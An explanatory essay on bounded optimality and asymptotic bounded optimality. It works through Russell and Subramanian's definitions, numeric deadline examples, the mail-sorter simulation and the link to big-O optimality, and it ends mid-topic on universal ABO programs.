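# Asymptotic bounded optimality, and whether the best programs approach perfect rationality as computing power grows

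## Perfect rationality and why real machines fall short of it

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging agents that must act before they could finish working out the ideal action. An agent meets it by running the best program its machine can run, given its environment and goal. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined the idea formally in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They also defined a more forgiving version, asymptotic bounded optimality, which compares programs only on sufficiently hard problems and allows for a difference in machine speed. Both notions replace an older ideal, perfect rationality, which requires the best choice on the available evidence and makes no allowance for the time that choosing takes. People often think the old ideal and the new standard will converge as computers get faster. Judging whether they will requires knowing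 what perfect rationality demands and why no chess computer, let alone a robot, satisfies it.

### Expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for whoever is choosing. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

Here $P$ is the option, the $x_i$ are its possible outcomes, the $p_i$ are their probabilities and $u$ is the utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal probability. If each euro counts as one unit of utility, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. A second bet has the same stakes but loses two times in three, so it is worth ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0. Someone who maximizes expected utility prefers the first bet to both the second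 bet and not betting at all. Choosing the first bet is right even if it loses €10, because in this theory the right choice depends on the odds at the time.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified the rule in 1944 by showing that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One such condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

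The sum above takes a few seconds to compute, but the theory ignores that time. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a case where this causes a problem. Suppose a person has to bet on some remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from the definition of π, and under the theory, people must act on everything that follows from what they know. So the person must compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could take this cost into account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suspected that any attempt to do so would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

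### Agents, programs and machines

Russell and Subramanian account for the time computation takes by separating an agent's behavior from what produces it. An *agent function* maps everything the agent has perceived so far to what it does at that moment. It can be pictured as a table with a row for every possible history of perceptions and a single action in each row. Doing nothing counts as an action, so an agent's slowness is part of its agent function, recorded as "nothing" in the rows for moments when it is still computing.

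An *agent program* is the code, and a *machine* (Russell and Subramanian write "architecture") runs it one time step at a time. At each step, the machine takes the current percept and the program's internal state, executes a finite number of instructions, and outputs a new internal state and an action. The program $l$ and the machine $M$ together determine the agent function, which is why it is written $Agent(l, M)$. The same chess program gives different agent functions on a laptop and on a pocket calculator, because at many moments the laptop has moved and the calculator has not.

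On the other side stands the environment: a set of states, a rule for how the agent's action changes the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives of it. Adding a utility function $U$, which scores the whole history of states, turns the environment into a *task environment*. The utility function belongs to the designer's problem. The agent need not contain any representation of it, just as a thermostat contains no theory of comfort. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face can put a probability distribution $p$ over a set $\mathbf{E}$ of them, and the value of an agent function is then its expected score:

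$$V(f, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(\mathit{effects}(f, E))$$

where $\mathit{effects}(f, E)$ is the history of states that results when an agent with function $f$ acts in environment $E$.

Russell and Subramanian's example is a standard personal computer playing chess under tournament rules against a population of human grandmasters. The environment is the board, the clock and the opponent. The percepts are the opponent's moves and the state of the clock, the actions are legal moves and waiting, and the utility is the number of points scored. The agent function specifies which move the computer plays in each position and how long it takes.

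### What perfect rationality requires

With these pieces the definition is short. A perfectly rational agent is one whose agent function has the highest expected utility of all agent functions:

$$f_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_f V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

Perfect rationality does not require omniscience. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe a pedestrian who is killed while crossing a street by a cargo door falling from an airliner. Crossing was rational, because it nearly always succeeds and the pedestrian could not have perceived the door coming. A pedestrian with door-detecting radar would have done better without being any more rational. An agent function can likewise respond only to percepts, so if two environments have looked exactly alike up to now, the agent has to do the same thing in both. Perfect rationality means making the best use of available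 information, and a perfectly rational agent can still be unlucky, be surprised or lose at chess. The "economic man" of textbooks is a more demanding ideal, because he has complete information and perfect foresight.

In their informal account, Russell and Subramanian take the expectation over the agent's own beliefs, but their formal definition uses the designer's probability distribution $p$. If $p$ is badly wrong, the function that counts as perfectly rational may do badly in the world.

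The definition requires the best entry in every row of the table, at the moment it is due. In chess, this means playing, at the right second, the move that gains the most expected points against these particular grandmasters. That move may differ from the best move against a perfect opponent, since some grandmasters have weaknesses worth exploiting. Russell and Subramanian assert that no possible program on their personal computer plays like this, because in any non-trivial environment a program usually cannot compute the optimal action before the next percept arrives. In a trivial environment such as noughts and crosses, a small stored table is enough for perfect play.

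### Feasible is narrower than computable

The rule that assigns a best move to every chess position is computable, meaning that some program eventually returns the right output for any input. Alpha-beta search is one such program. It explores the tree of moves and replies, skipping branches that cannot affect the result, and finds the best move against perfect play if it runs to the end of the game tree.

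A chess program that searches to the end of the game tree would eventually find the best move, but in a tournament game it would run out of time first and lose. The agent function it actually produces is to make no move, which is about as far from $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ as a chess program can get.

Russell and Subramanian therefore call an agent function *feasible* on a machine $M$ if some program on $M$ produces it, with every output at its proper time:

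$$Feasible(M) = \{ f \mid \exists\, l \in \mathcal{L}_M,\ f = Agent(l, M) \}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that the machine can run. The feasible functions are far fewer than the computable ones. The two notions also differ in what they depend on. Computability is the same for every general-purpose computer, if memory is no object, whereas feasibility changes with the hardware. In these terms the defect of perfect rationality as a goal for engineers is that $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ usually lies outside $Feasible(M)$.

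Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, because it leads to the question of what to do when one cannot calculate what to do. The formal definitions do not support so strong a claim. The function $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is well defined whatever machine the agent has, and one can ask how far a real agent's score falls below that of $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$. The function is unusable only as an instruction, because no program can carry it out.

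### Right in the end, but too late

Artificial intelligence research long worked with a weaker standard, *calculative rationality*. A system meets it if it eventually returns the choice that would have been rational when it began deliberating. The exhaustive chess program does so, but Russell and Subramanian remark that such a program may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to choose the right move. If three minutes are allowed per move, that is more than 10<sup>34</sup> times the age of the universe.

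John McCarthy, a founder of AI, held that researchers should first find designs that could reach the right answer in principle and worry about practice later. Russell and Subramanian think he was probably right for the early years. Researchers then usually added shortcuts and approximations to such a design, hoping to end up near perfect rationality. But a theory of correctness in principle doesn't show which shortcuts to take, so builders of real systems resorted to trial and error. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman instead proposed restricting the environment so that problems stay easy enough for a system to find the right answer in time. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil strongly opposed this proposal.

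Russell and Subramanian also believe, though they admit they have not proved it, that designs that are right in principle may be poor starting points for finding the program that does best under a time limit. If so, a good program for a slow machine need not resemble a perfect program cut short.

### Choosing what to compute

The natural fix is to treat thinking as one of the things an agent chooses. For each decision, a system with *metalevel rationality* finds the best combination of computations and action, where the computations must select the action. In chess, each computation is a search step that examines one more position. The idea is appealing because a game offers billions of lines of play, and Russell observes that a human player examines a few dozen at most, wasting no time on replies that the opponent would be stupid to make.

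Taken as an exact standard, though, metalevel rationality can depend on luck. Suppose there is a time limit for each move. Of all the search sequences that finish in time, the metalevel-rational player runs one that ends on the best move. That sequence may stop at the best move only by luck, when a little more search would have replaced it with a worse one, which is why Russell and Subramanian call the agreement with perfect rationality "accidental". To pick such a sequence on purpose, a machine would have to know in advance where the various searches lead, which is often harder than finding a good move. They object that the standard leaves out the time these higher-level computations take.

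Later work has sharpened the objection. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves hardness results for three central problems of this kind, which are evidence that no efficient method handles every case. The problems include how to divide deliberation among the actions under consideration and which few pieces of information to gather to determine the state of the world. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) adds a regress. If $U(\pi)$ is the utility of a policy $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ is the cost of evaluating it, a sensible agent maximizes $U'(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi)$. But computing $U'$ has its own cost $C'$, which requires a further correction, and so on. A faster computer reduces each of these costs but does not end the regress.

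Reasoning about reasoning is still useful. Rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead are crude versions of it, and they work. But Russell and Subramanian object that such rules haven't been shown to be the best available. They propose optimizing over whole programs, since the program is what a designer controls.

### Good and Simon

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a forerunner of metalevel rationality in 1971, when he distinguished "type I" rationality, which is perfect rationality, from "type II", which maximizes expected utility after accounting for the time and effort that deliberation takes. Russell and Subramanian read type II as a requirement on each separate decision. They concede that Good may instead have meant an agent designed to limit that time and effort in general, which would be closer to their own view.

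The economist Herbert Simon started from human beings. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out to replace the "global rationality" of economic theory with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have. He later named the subject bounded rationality. His best-known mechanism is satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level, searches, and takes the first option that reaches it. For example, a seller who sets an acceptable price of $15,000 for a house takes the first offer at or above that figure. Simon estimated that a procedure of this kind cut some 10<sup>24</sup> possible lines of play to fewer than 100 in two middle-game chess positions. Satisficing shows how a limited agent can choose, but not which procedure is best for a given agent. Russell and Subramanian fault Simon's work for adjusting only the aspiration level and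 leaving the agent's design fixed.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) expected the advice of decision theory to change "as computers become more and more powerful". The argument that the best programs approach perfect rationality starts from the fact that the set of feasible agent functions depends on the machine, while the perfectly rational agent function does not. Even the chess program that is 10<sup>50</sup> times too slow would need only about 166 doublings of speed to be on time. If limited computation keeps real agents from perfect rationality, does that obstacle disappear as computation grows?

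## The best program for a given machine

Whether faster computers approach perfect rationality depends on how well the best program on each computer can do. Russell and Subramanian define this precisely. They use the same scoring rule as perfect rationality, but select the best from the programs a given machine can run instead of from all agent functions.

### The definition

A program running on a machine produces an agent function, so the program can take over that function's score:

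$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = V(Agent(l, M), \mathbf{E})$$

Slow programs need no separate penalty. If a chess program searches too long, it loses on time, and the loss is part of the history that the utility function $U$ scores.

A bounded-optimal agent runs a program with the highest score of this kind:

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Perfect rationality takes the same maximum over every agent function, feasible or not. Since $Feasible(M)$ is only a part of that larger set, no program can outscore $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$, and a program can equal it only if some perfectly rational agent function happens to be feasible on the machine. Several programs may tie for first place, but the winning score is a single number. Call it the best attainable value, $B(M)$:

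$$B(M) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \le V(f_{\mathrm{opt}}, \mathbf{E})$$

To show that a best program exists, Russell and Subramanian return to their chess computer and give it 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2<sup>26</sup> bits, or about 67 million, so the memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and a much smaller number play legal chess. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one must do best under tournament conditions. The argument's weakness is that it uses no knowledge of chess, so it doesn't show what the best program looks like. Russell and Subramanian say they are not yet ready to identify it.

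Unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality is always within the machine's reach, because the standard is the score of a program that does run there.

### Programs instead of moves

Optimizing over programs changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose that in some chess position ten more seconds of search would uncover a winning sacrifice. A perfectly rational player makes the sacrifice, and a player with metalevel rationality searches exactly the line that leads to it. A bounded-optimal program may miss it and still be the best program for its machine. Any program that searched ten seconds longer here might also do so in thousands of similar-looking positions where there is nothing to find, and lose more games on time than it won by finding sacrifices.

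The distinction between optimal programs and optimal behaviour is central to work on human thinking by the psychologist Richard Lewis and the computer scientists Howes and Singh. In *Computational Rationality* (2014), they argue that an optimal program can be defined precisely in a way that takes the machine's limits into account, but that optimal behaviour cannot, unless one is tacitly thinking of the program that produces it.

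Russell and Subramanian note that metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide for an agent built to make a single decision in a single situation. Its program does not have to trade performance in one situation against performance in another. It would not need to search either, because the designer could store the right move in it. Deliberation is useful only when one program has to handle many situations that the designer cannot list in advance.

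Moving the choice to the level of programs also stops the regress in metalevel rationality, where deciding what to compute itself takes computation. Lewis and colleagues separate the resources needed to run the best program from those needed to find it. The agent uses the first, and its score already reflects them. The second must come from whoever or whatever supplies the program, such as an engineer, evolution or a learning process, and they can be enormous. But the agent itself does not have to solve the optimization problem to count as bounded-optimal.

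Moral philosophy made a similar move when some utilitarians began judging general rules for acting instead of individual acts. They were responding to conflicts between individual and social interests, not to the difficulty of calculation. A closer parallel is Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department should admit doctoral students. No committee can study every file as fully as the decision deserves, so it makes sense for the department to improve its procedure instead. Russell and Subramanian agree with Dennett that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating".

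### A machine simple enough for proofs

Nobody can produce $l_{\mathrm{opt}}$ for chess and prove that it is best, so Russell and Subramanian turn to a much smaller world where this is possible.

Their environments are *episodic*. Each episode poses one problem and ends when the agent acts, after which the environment resets to a new problem drawn from a fixed probability distribution. Total utility is the sum of the utilities from each episode, so a program that does better on the average episode does better overall. For an automatic mail sorter, an episode begins when a letter arrives and ends when the machine sends it to a bin, and missorting one letter doesn't make the next one harder to sort. Chess is not episodic, because each move affects later positions.

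The machine holds a stock of decision procedures, or *rules*, each of which takes the problem and recommends an action. Each rule has a quality $q$, which is the expected utility of its recommended action if the agent takes it at the start of the episode, and a run time $t$. A program is a fixed list of rules, which the machine runs one after another on the same problem. When time is up or the list is finished, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule that has run to completion.

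A small example with three rules makes the results easy to check:

- $r_1$ has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds
- $r_2$ has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds
- $r_3$ has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds

Which program is best depends on how delay affects utility, and Russell and Subramanian treat three possibilities.

With a **fixed deadline**, the agent knows that it has until time $t_d$. An action earns the same utility at any moment before then, and nothing done afterwards makes any difference. Russell and Subramanian define this condition mostly through the utility function rather than the environment. A starter's pistol also marks a moment in time, but a runner must not act before it. The two cases differ in how acting before or after that moment affects the score.

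Under a fixed deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. With 6 seconds available, that rule is $r_2$, and with 7 or more it is $r_3$. Running $r_1$ first would provide an early answer, but that has no value when the agent knows that nobody will interrupt it.

**A fixed cost of time.** Here there is no deadline, but every second costs the same amount $c$, as when a taxi waits with its meter running. The agent finishes its whole list before acting, so the program's value is the best quality on the list minus the cost of all the time used:

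$$V = \max_i q_i - c \sum_i t_i$$

Again one rule is enough, because running another adds to the time penalty and only the better of the two answers counts. The best choice is the rule with the highest value of $q_i - c\,t_i$. If the penalty is 0.05 per second, $r_3$ is worth 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, $r_2$ is worth 0.25 and $r_1$ only 0.10. If it is 0.12 per second, every rule loses more than it gains, and an agent that has to run one should run $r_1$, which loses least. Russell and Subramanian concede that no real environment has exactly this form. Utilities have a finite range, so a constant penalty per second cannot accumulate forever.

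**A deadline at an unknown time.** The agent knows only how likely its time is to run out at each moment. A signal called the *herald* arrives at the deadline, and an agent that responds immediately is still in time. Russell and Subramanian leave aside the harder case without a herald, in which the agent must decide for itself when to stop. Their example of that case is a researcher who can publish a paper now or improve it and risk a rival publishing first.

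When the deadline is uncertain, quick but poor rules can be useful even if slower, better ones are available, because they give the agent an answer in case the deadline comes early. The best program may therefore be a sequence of rules.

### Working out the three-rule example

Suppose that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. Let $T_i$ be the time at which the $i$-th rule on the list finishes, $P_d(t)$ the probability that the deadline has come by time $t$, and $Q_i$ the best quality among the first $i$ rules. A program $s$ with $m$ rules then has the value

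$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[P_d(T_{i+1}) - P_d(T_i)\right] Q_i$$

where $P_d(T_{m+1})$ counts as 1, because after the last rule the agent simply keeps its best answer. Each bracket is the probability that the deadline falls after one rule has finished and before the next one has.

Take the program that runs $r_1$ and then $r_2$. The first rule finishes at 2 seconds and the second at 7. With probability 0.2 the deadline comes before either has finished and the agent gets nothing. With probability 0.5 it comes between 2 and 7 seconds, when the agent has only the answer from $r_1$. With probability 0.3 it comes later, and the agent can use the answer from $r_2$. The value is

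$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25$$

The other programs that run their rules in order of increasing quality are few enough to list.

| Program | Rules finish at | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 2 s | 0.16 |
| $r_2$ | 5 s | 0.25 |
| $r_3$ | 7 s | 0.21 |
| $r_1, r_2$ | 2 s, 7 s | 0.25 |
| $r_1, r_3$ | 2 s, 9 s | 0.21 |
| $r_2, r_3$ | 5 s, 12 s | 0.25 |
| $r_1, r_2, r_3$ | 2 s, 7 s, 14 s | 0.25 |

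So $B(M)$ is 0.25, and four programs reach it. The rule with the best answers, $r_3$, is a poor choice alone because 70% of the time the deadline comes before it finishes. If its answer took no time to compute, it would score 0.7.

The tie between $r_2$ alone and $r_1$ followed by $r_2$ depends on the particular numbers chosen. Running $r_1$ first gives the agent an answer of quality 0.2 between 2 and 5 seconds, when it would otherwise have none, and this raises the score by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. But it also delays $r_2$ by two seconds. If the deadline falls between 5 and 7 seconds, the agent has an answer of quality 0.2 instead of 0.5, which lowers the score by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and cancels the gain. If $r_1$ had quality 0.3, the sequence $r_1, r_2$ would score 0.30, against 0.25 for the best single rule, so a sequence can be strictly better than any rule alone.

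Two of the tied programs end with $r_3$, which does no harm even though it can never finish before the last possible deadline in those programs. Russell and Subramanian prove that adding a rule of higher quality to the end of a list never lowers the list's value when the deadline is uncertain and a herald announces it, because the machine keeps its previous answer while the new rule runs. They also prove that there is always a best program that runs its rules in order of increasing quality, because time spent on a worse rule after a better one is wasted.

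The ordering result reduces the number of lists to consider, but 40 rules still allow 2<sup>40</sup> ordered lists, about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm avoids scoring each one by filling in a table with the best value of any list that ends with a given rule at a given time. Each entry extends an earlier one. Adding a rule of quality $q_i$ after one of quality $q_k$ gains $q_i - q_k$ if the new rule finishes before the deadline. The number of steps is proportional to $n^2 L$, where $n$ is the number of rules and $L$ is their total run time. For 40 rules that take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, $n^2 L$ is about 1.3 million. Russell and Subramanian also give faster methods for uniformly or exponentially distributed deadlines, with running times that do not depend on $L$.

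Unlike the chess example, these theorems give a specific program and a proof that no other program on the machine beats it. This is possible because the machine is so restricted. Its programs are lists of ready-made rules, and no program can make one rule build on another's partial results or look at a letter before deciding how long to spend on it. If a machine allowed these things, its best program might be much better, but it would also be much harder to identify.

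### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian then ask how much a best sequence of neural networks gains in practice over a single network. In 1992, Bernhard Boser and colleagues described a system that read postal codes using a single neural network on a chip. The alternative is to run several networks in turn, from quick and rough to slow and accurate, and use the best answer available when the next letter arrives.

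The simulation gives a letter in the right bin a utility of 1 and a letter in the wrong bin 0. A network's quality is then the probability that it reads the code correctly. The sorter can also send a letter to a reject bin, which takes no time and is worth at least as much as a wrong delivery. Jams cannot occur, because the arrival of the next letter serves as the herald and the machine responds at once.

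Russell and Subramanian supply 40 networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds and assume that a network's accuracy rises with its run time $t$ as

$$p = 1 - e^{-0.9t}$$

On this curve, a 1-second network reads 59% of codes correctly, a 2-second network 83% and a 5-second network 99%. The times between letters are drawn from Poisson distributions with various means. The best sequence is compared with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which pick the network that will finish before the next letter arrives in 50% or 90% of cases. All four can use the reject bin as a fallback.

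The best sequence and the best single network both achieve the most utility per second when letters arrive at an average of about 6 a minute. At that rate, the sequence does about 7% better on the same hardware, so the gain comes entirely from the better program. The best sequence was bound to do at least as well, because a single network is a sequence of length one, but the simulation shows the size of the gain.

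The reason for the advantage depends on how fast letters arrive. When they arrive slowly, running a quick network before a slow one mainly reduces the number of rejected letters, because the sorter has some reading of the code even if the next letter comes early. When letters arrive every 1 to 4 seconds, a few short networks do better than one longer network. The rules of thumb are less dependable. Choosing a network with a 90% chance of finishing works badly when the mail is fast, but about as well as the best single network once letters are more than 4 seconds apart. Choosing one with a 50% chance works well only for very fast mail, and does far worse than the best single network when the average gap exceeds 5 seconds.

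In another run, Russell and Subramanian kept the average gap between arrivals at 20 seconds but varied how regular the arrivals were. The sequence's performance hardly changed, but its advantage over the single network grew as the arrivals became less predictable. They conclude that a limited agent in an unpredictable world should have a range of responses, from crude to sophisticated.

The direction of this result is more certain than the 7% figure, because the accuracy curve is assumed, not measured from real networks. Russell and Subramanian say that the constant 0.9 does not matter, since one can choose any unit of time. But their networks' running times are whole numbers of seconds, which fixes the unit, and they attribute some of the patterns to constants above about 0.5. A flatter curve, on which accuracy kept improving for longer, could give a different gain.

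### Best for what, and on what?

A program is bounded-optimal only relative to a machine, a distribution over environments and a utility function. Lewis and colleagues treat these as the inputs to an "optimal program problem", and changing any of them can change the solution. Eric Horvitz began using the term "bounded optimality" in 1987. *Bounded optimality*, an overview on his website, likewise notes that different sets of constraints define different classes of bounded optimality.

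The role of the machine is clearest in a psychology experiment that Lewis and colleagues analyse. Participants hear a tone and see a pattern at about the same time. They must name the pitch aloud and press a button for the pattern. They earn more for speed but lose points if the button press comes first. Human timing is noisy, so anyone who aims for the smallest gap will sometimes respond in the wrong order, and a short wait before pressing the button can improve their score. The best length for that wait depends on the mind's machinery, which psychologists disagree about. In one model, ACT-R, the mind can select only one response at a time, while in another, EPIC, it can select several at once. Lewis and colleagues therefore set up a separate problem for each model, with the same task and payments, and propose comparing the solutions with how people respond.

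The best program depends just as much on the environments. In the three-rule example, if the deadline always fell within 5 seconds, $r_2$ would never finish in time. Its score would drop from a tie for first place to 0, and the best program would run $r_1$ and score 0.12. Lewis and colleagues cite John Anderson and Lael Schooler's work on human forgetting. People become less likely to need a piece of information as time passes, so a memory that lets it fade at a matching rate is well adapted to ordinary life. The same memory may look defective in a laboratory test where old and new items come up equally often.

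Changing the utility can also change the best sequence, even when the machine and the mail stay the same. Suppose the post office values a rejected letter at 0.9 of a correctly sorted one, because a clerk can deal with it cheaply. The 1-second and 2-second networks, with accuracies of 59% and 83%, are then worse than rejecting the letter immediately, so the best sequence drops them.

A program can therefore be bounded-optimal without being good in absolute terms. The best chess program for a pocket calculator may play dreadful chess. A program on a modern computer could beat it in every game and still not be bounded-optimal, because the modern computer could run something better. A bounded-optimal program may also no longer be bounded-optimal if the processor changes. The run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds are for one machine at one speed, so every score in the table must be recalculated for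 a faster one.

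## What asymptotic bounded optimality says, and what it does not

A designer who proved a program bounded-optimal on one machine would therefore have to start again on the next. Russell and Subramanian suspected that such a strict standard would yield few interesting general results, so they adapted a looser one from the theory of algorithms. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal (ABO) if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently hard problems as any other program does on the original machine.

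### The definition

ABO needs a measure of difficulty, so let $n(E)$ be the complexity of an environment $E$. In the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, it could be the number of cities. The class $\mathbf{E}$ has to contain environments of unlimited complexity. At each level of complexity, a program gets the score it earns in its worst environment:

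$$V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E}) = \min_{E \in \mathbf{E},\; n(E) = n} V(l, M, E)$$

A program $l$ is worst-case ABO on the machine $M$ if

$$\exists k, n_0 \;\; \forall l', n: \quad n > n_0 \Rightarrow V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

where $kM$ is a version of $M$ that runs $k$ times faster. A parallel definition for memory gives the machine $k$ times more memory instead.

The formula introduces two constants, a speedup $k$ and a threshold $n_0$, before the rival program $l'$ and the complexity $n$, so the same pair must work against every rival and at every complexity above the threshold. A program that needed twice the speed at $n = 1{,}000$, four times at $n = 2{,}000$ and so on without limit would not satisfy the definition.

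The rival can be a different program at each level. At $n = 1{,}000$, it may be a specialist that handles only problems of exactly that size. So at each level above $n_0$, an ABO program with its speedup has to match the best worst-case score that any program can reach on $M$. Failures on easier problems don't count, however bad they are. The two worst-case scores being compared may come from different environments.

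Russell and Subramanian describe such a program as "basically along the right lines", since it lacks only a faster machine. They would be happy with one unless $k$ were enormous. A program with $k = 10^{50}$ would meet the definition but be as useless in practice as the exhaustive chess program.

There is also an average-case version, for a designer who has a probability distribution over the environments:

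$$\exists k \;\; \forall l': \quad V(l, kM, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l', M, \mathbf{E})$$

This version contains no $n$, and despite its name nothing in it goes to infinity. Since the program has to match every rival on $M$, the condition amounts to $V(l, kM, \mathbf{E}) \ge B(M)$. A slow program can meet this condition if a faster machine makes up the difference, but a program whose answers stay poor at any speed cannot. In the mail-sorting example, with a deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds, the best attainable value was 0.25. The slow rule $r_3$ scored only 0.21 alone, but it reaches 0.25 on a machine 9% faster, so it is average-case ABO. The quick rule $r_1$ isn't, because its answers have a quality of 0.2 and no speedup improves them.

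Russell and Subramanian work with the worst-case version and say that the average-case version gives almost identical results. The two versions coincide for their rule-running machine because a rule's quality depends only on its running time, not on the difficulty of the input.

### The connection with big-O notation

Computer scientists have long compared algorithms in this way. An algorithm has complexity $O(f(n))$ if, for inputs above some size, its worst-case running time is at most a constant multiple of $f(n)$. One sorting method may take about $n \log_2 n$ steps and another about $n^2$. The second takes about 100 times as long for a thousand items, and about 50,000 times as long for a million. This ratio keeps growing with the number of items, so a large enough input will outweigh any fixed speedup of the second method. Replacing a multiplication by 2 with a slightly faster machine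 instruction saves at most a constant factor, so theorists don't count it as a real advance.

An algorithm is classically optimal if no other algorithm beats it by more than a constant factor on large inputs. If $T^*_a(n)$ is the longest that algorithm $a$ takes on any input of size $n$, the condition is

$$\exists k, n_0 \;\; \forall a', n: \quad n > n_0 \Rightarrow T^*_a(n) \le k\, T^*_{a'}(n)$$

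This has the same form as the definition of ABO, with running time in place of utility, and Russell and Subramanian prove that it is a special case of ABO. They consider environments that present one problem. A correct answer has utility $u(T)$, which is always positive and falls as the running time $T$ rises, and a wrong answer has utility 0. The machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, so problems of every size fit on it.

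A machine $k$ times faster cuts the running time from $T$ to $T/k$. The ABO condition for two correct programs then becomes

$$u\!\left(\frac{T^*_l(n)}{k}\right) \ge u\!\left(T^*_{l'}(n)\right)$$

Because less time always means more utility, this holds exactly when $T^*_l(n) \le k\, T^*_{l'}(n)$, which is the classical condition. So a program is classically optimal for a problem if and only if it is worst-case ABO in the matching environments. ABO extends classical optimality to tasks where an agent can trade the quality of an answer against the time it takes, as a chess player does.

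ABO inherits a weakness from big-O notation, which drops constants however large they are. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) describes a general problem solver whose running time, on any well-defined class of problems, is at most $1 + \epsilon$ times that of the fastest program, plus a constant that is the same for every problem in the class. The value of $\epsilon$ can be tiny, but the constant may be huge. The threshold $n_0$ in the definition of ABO may also be huge, so a program may be ABO and still be hopeless on every problem that anyone will ever need to solve.

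### Why the machine gets faster instead of the deadline later

In the classical case, running an algorithm on a machine $k$ times faster is equivalent to allowing it $k$ times longer. This isn't true for agents in general, because a program may set its own stopping time. A chess program that budgets three minutes for a move will play after three minutes even if it is allowed nine. Extra time also doesn't help when time costs money. In the taxi example, with a cost of 0.05 per second, $r_3$ was worth 0.35. On a machine four times faster, it finishes in 1.75 seconds and is worth about 0.61, whereas taking longer would only reduce its value.

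One could instead slow down the whole environment by a factor of $k$, including the opponent, the clock and the taxi meter. Russell and Subramanian consider this a less realistic version of the same comparison, because engineers can buy a faster computer but cannot slow down the environment.

The definition uses the speedup to compare programs and doesn't assume that hardware will improve. Russell and Subramanian speculate that ABO designs would remain good over fairly wide variations in speed, memory and environmental complexity. Their speculation applies to machines that are neither so small that a slight change in speed significantly alters the best design, nor so powerful that they can compute classically optimal decisions in time.

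### An ABO program can be far from perfect

In the worst-case definition, the complexity of the environment grows without limit while the speedup stays constant. The definition compares the program only with other programs, not with the perfectly rational agent. Russell and Subramanian give no example in which these two comparisons give different results, but one is easy to make up.

Suppose that the best program for a machine of speed $s$ scores

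$$\frac{s}{s + n}$$

in environments of complexity $n$, and that the perfectly rational agent scores 1 in all of them. A second program needs three times the speed to do as well, so on the same machine it scores

$$\frac{s/3}{s/3 + n} = \frac{s}{s + 3n}$$

Replacing $s$ with $3s$ in the second formula gives $3s/(3s + 3n)$, which equals $s/(s+n)$. So the second program on a machine three times faster matches the best program on the original machine at every complexity, which makes it ABO with $k = 3$. With $s = 100$, the scores on the original machine are as follows.

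| Complexity $n$ | Best program | Second program | Perfectly rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 1 |

Both programs are ABO, and both scores fall towards 0 as the environments get harder. The permitted speedup adds little to the score in hard environments. At $n = 10{,}000$, tripling the machine's speed raises the best program's score only from about 0.01 to about 0.03.

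A program can also approach perfect rationality without being ABO. Suppose a third program scores $s/(s + n^2)$. It needs a speedup of $n$ to match the best program at complexity $n$, so no constant speedup is enough and the program is not ABO. Yet at any fixed level of complexity, its score approaches 1 as the machine gets faster. Being ABO is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to approach perfect rationality on faster machines.

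With a fixed deadline, even a program that does nothing can satisfy the worst-case definition. Suppose that the right answer depends on the whole input, that the input grows with $n$, and that a late or wrong answer earns nothing. Beyond some size, no program on $M$ can read the input in time, so every program has a worst-case score of 0 and satisfies the definition with $k = 1$. ABO separates good designs from bad ones only if some program on $M$ still has a worst-case score above 0 on very hard problems.

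### One program for every deadline

A program that is ABO for one deadline may be poor for another, and a designer often doesn't know how urgent the task will be. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for *universal* ABO programs, which are ABO for every utility function in a family. The functions in a family agree on which actions are better and differ only in how delay affects the score. A single family can cover every fixed deadline, every penalty per second of delay and every probability distribution for an uncertain deadline.

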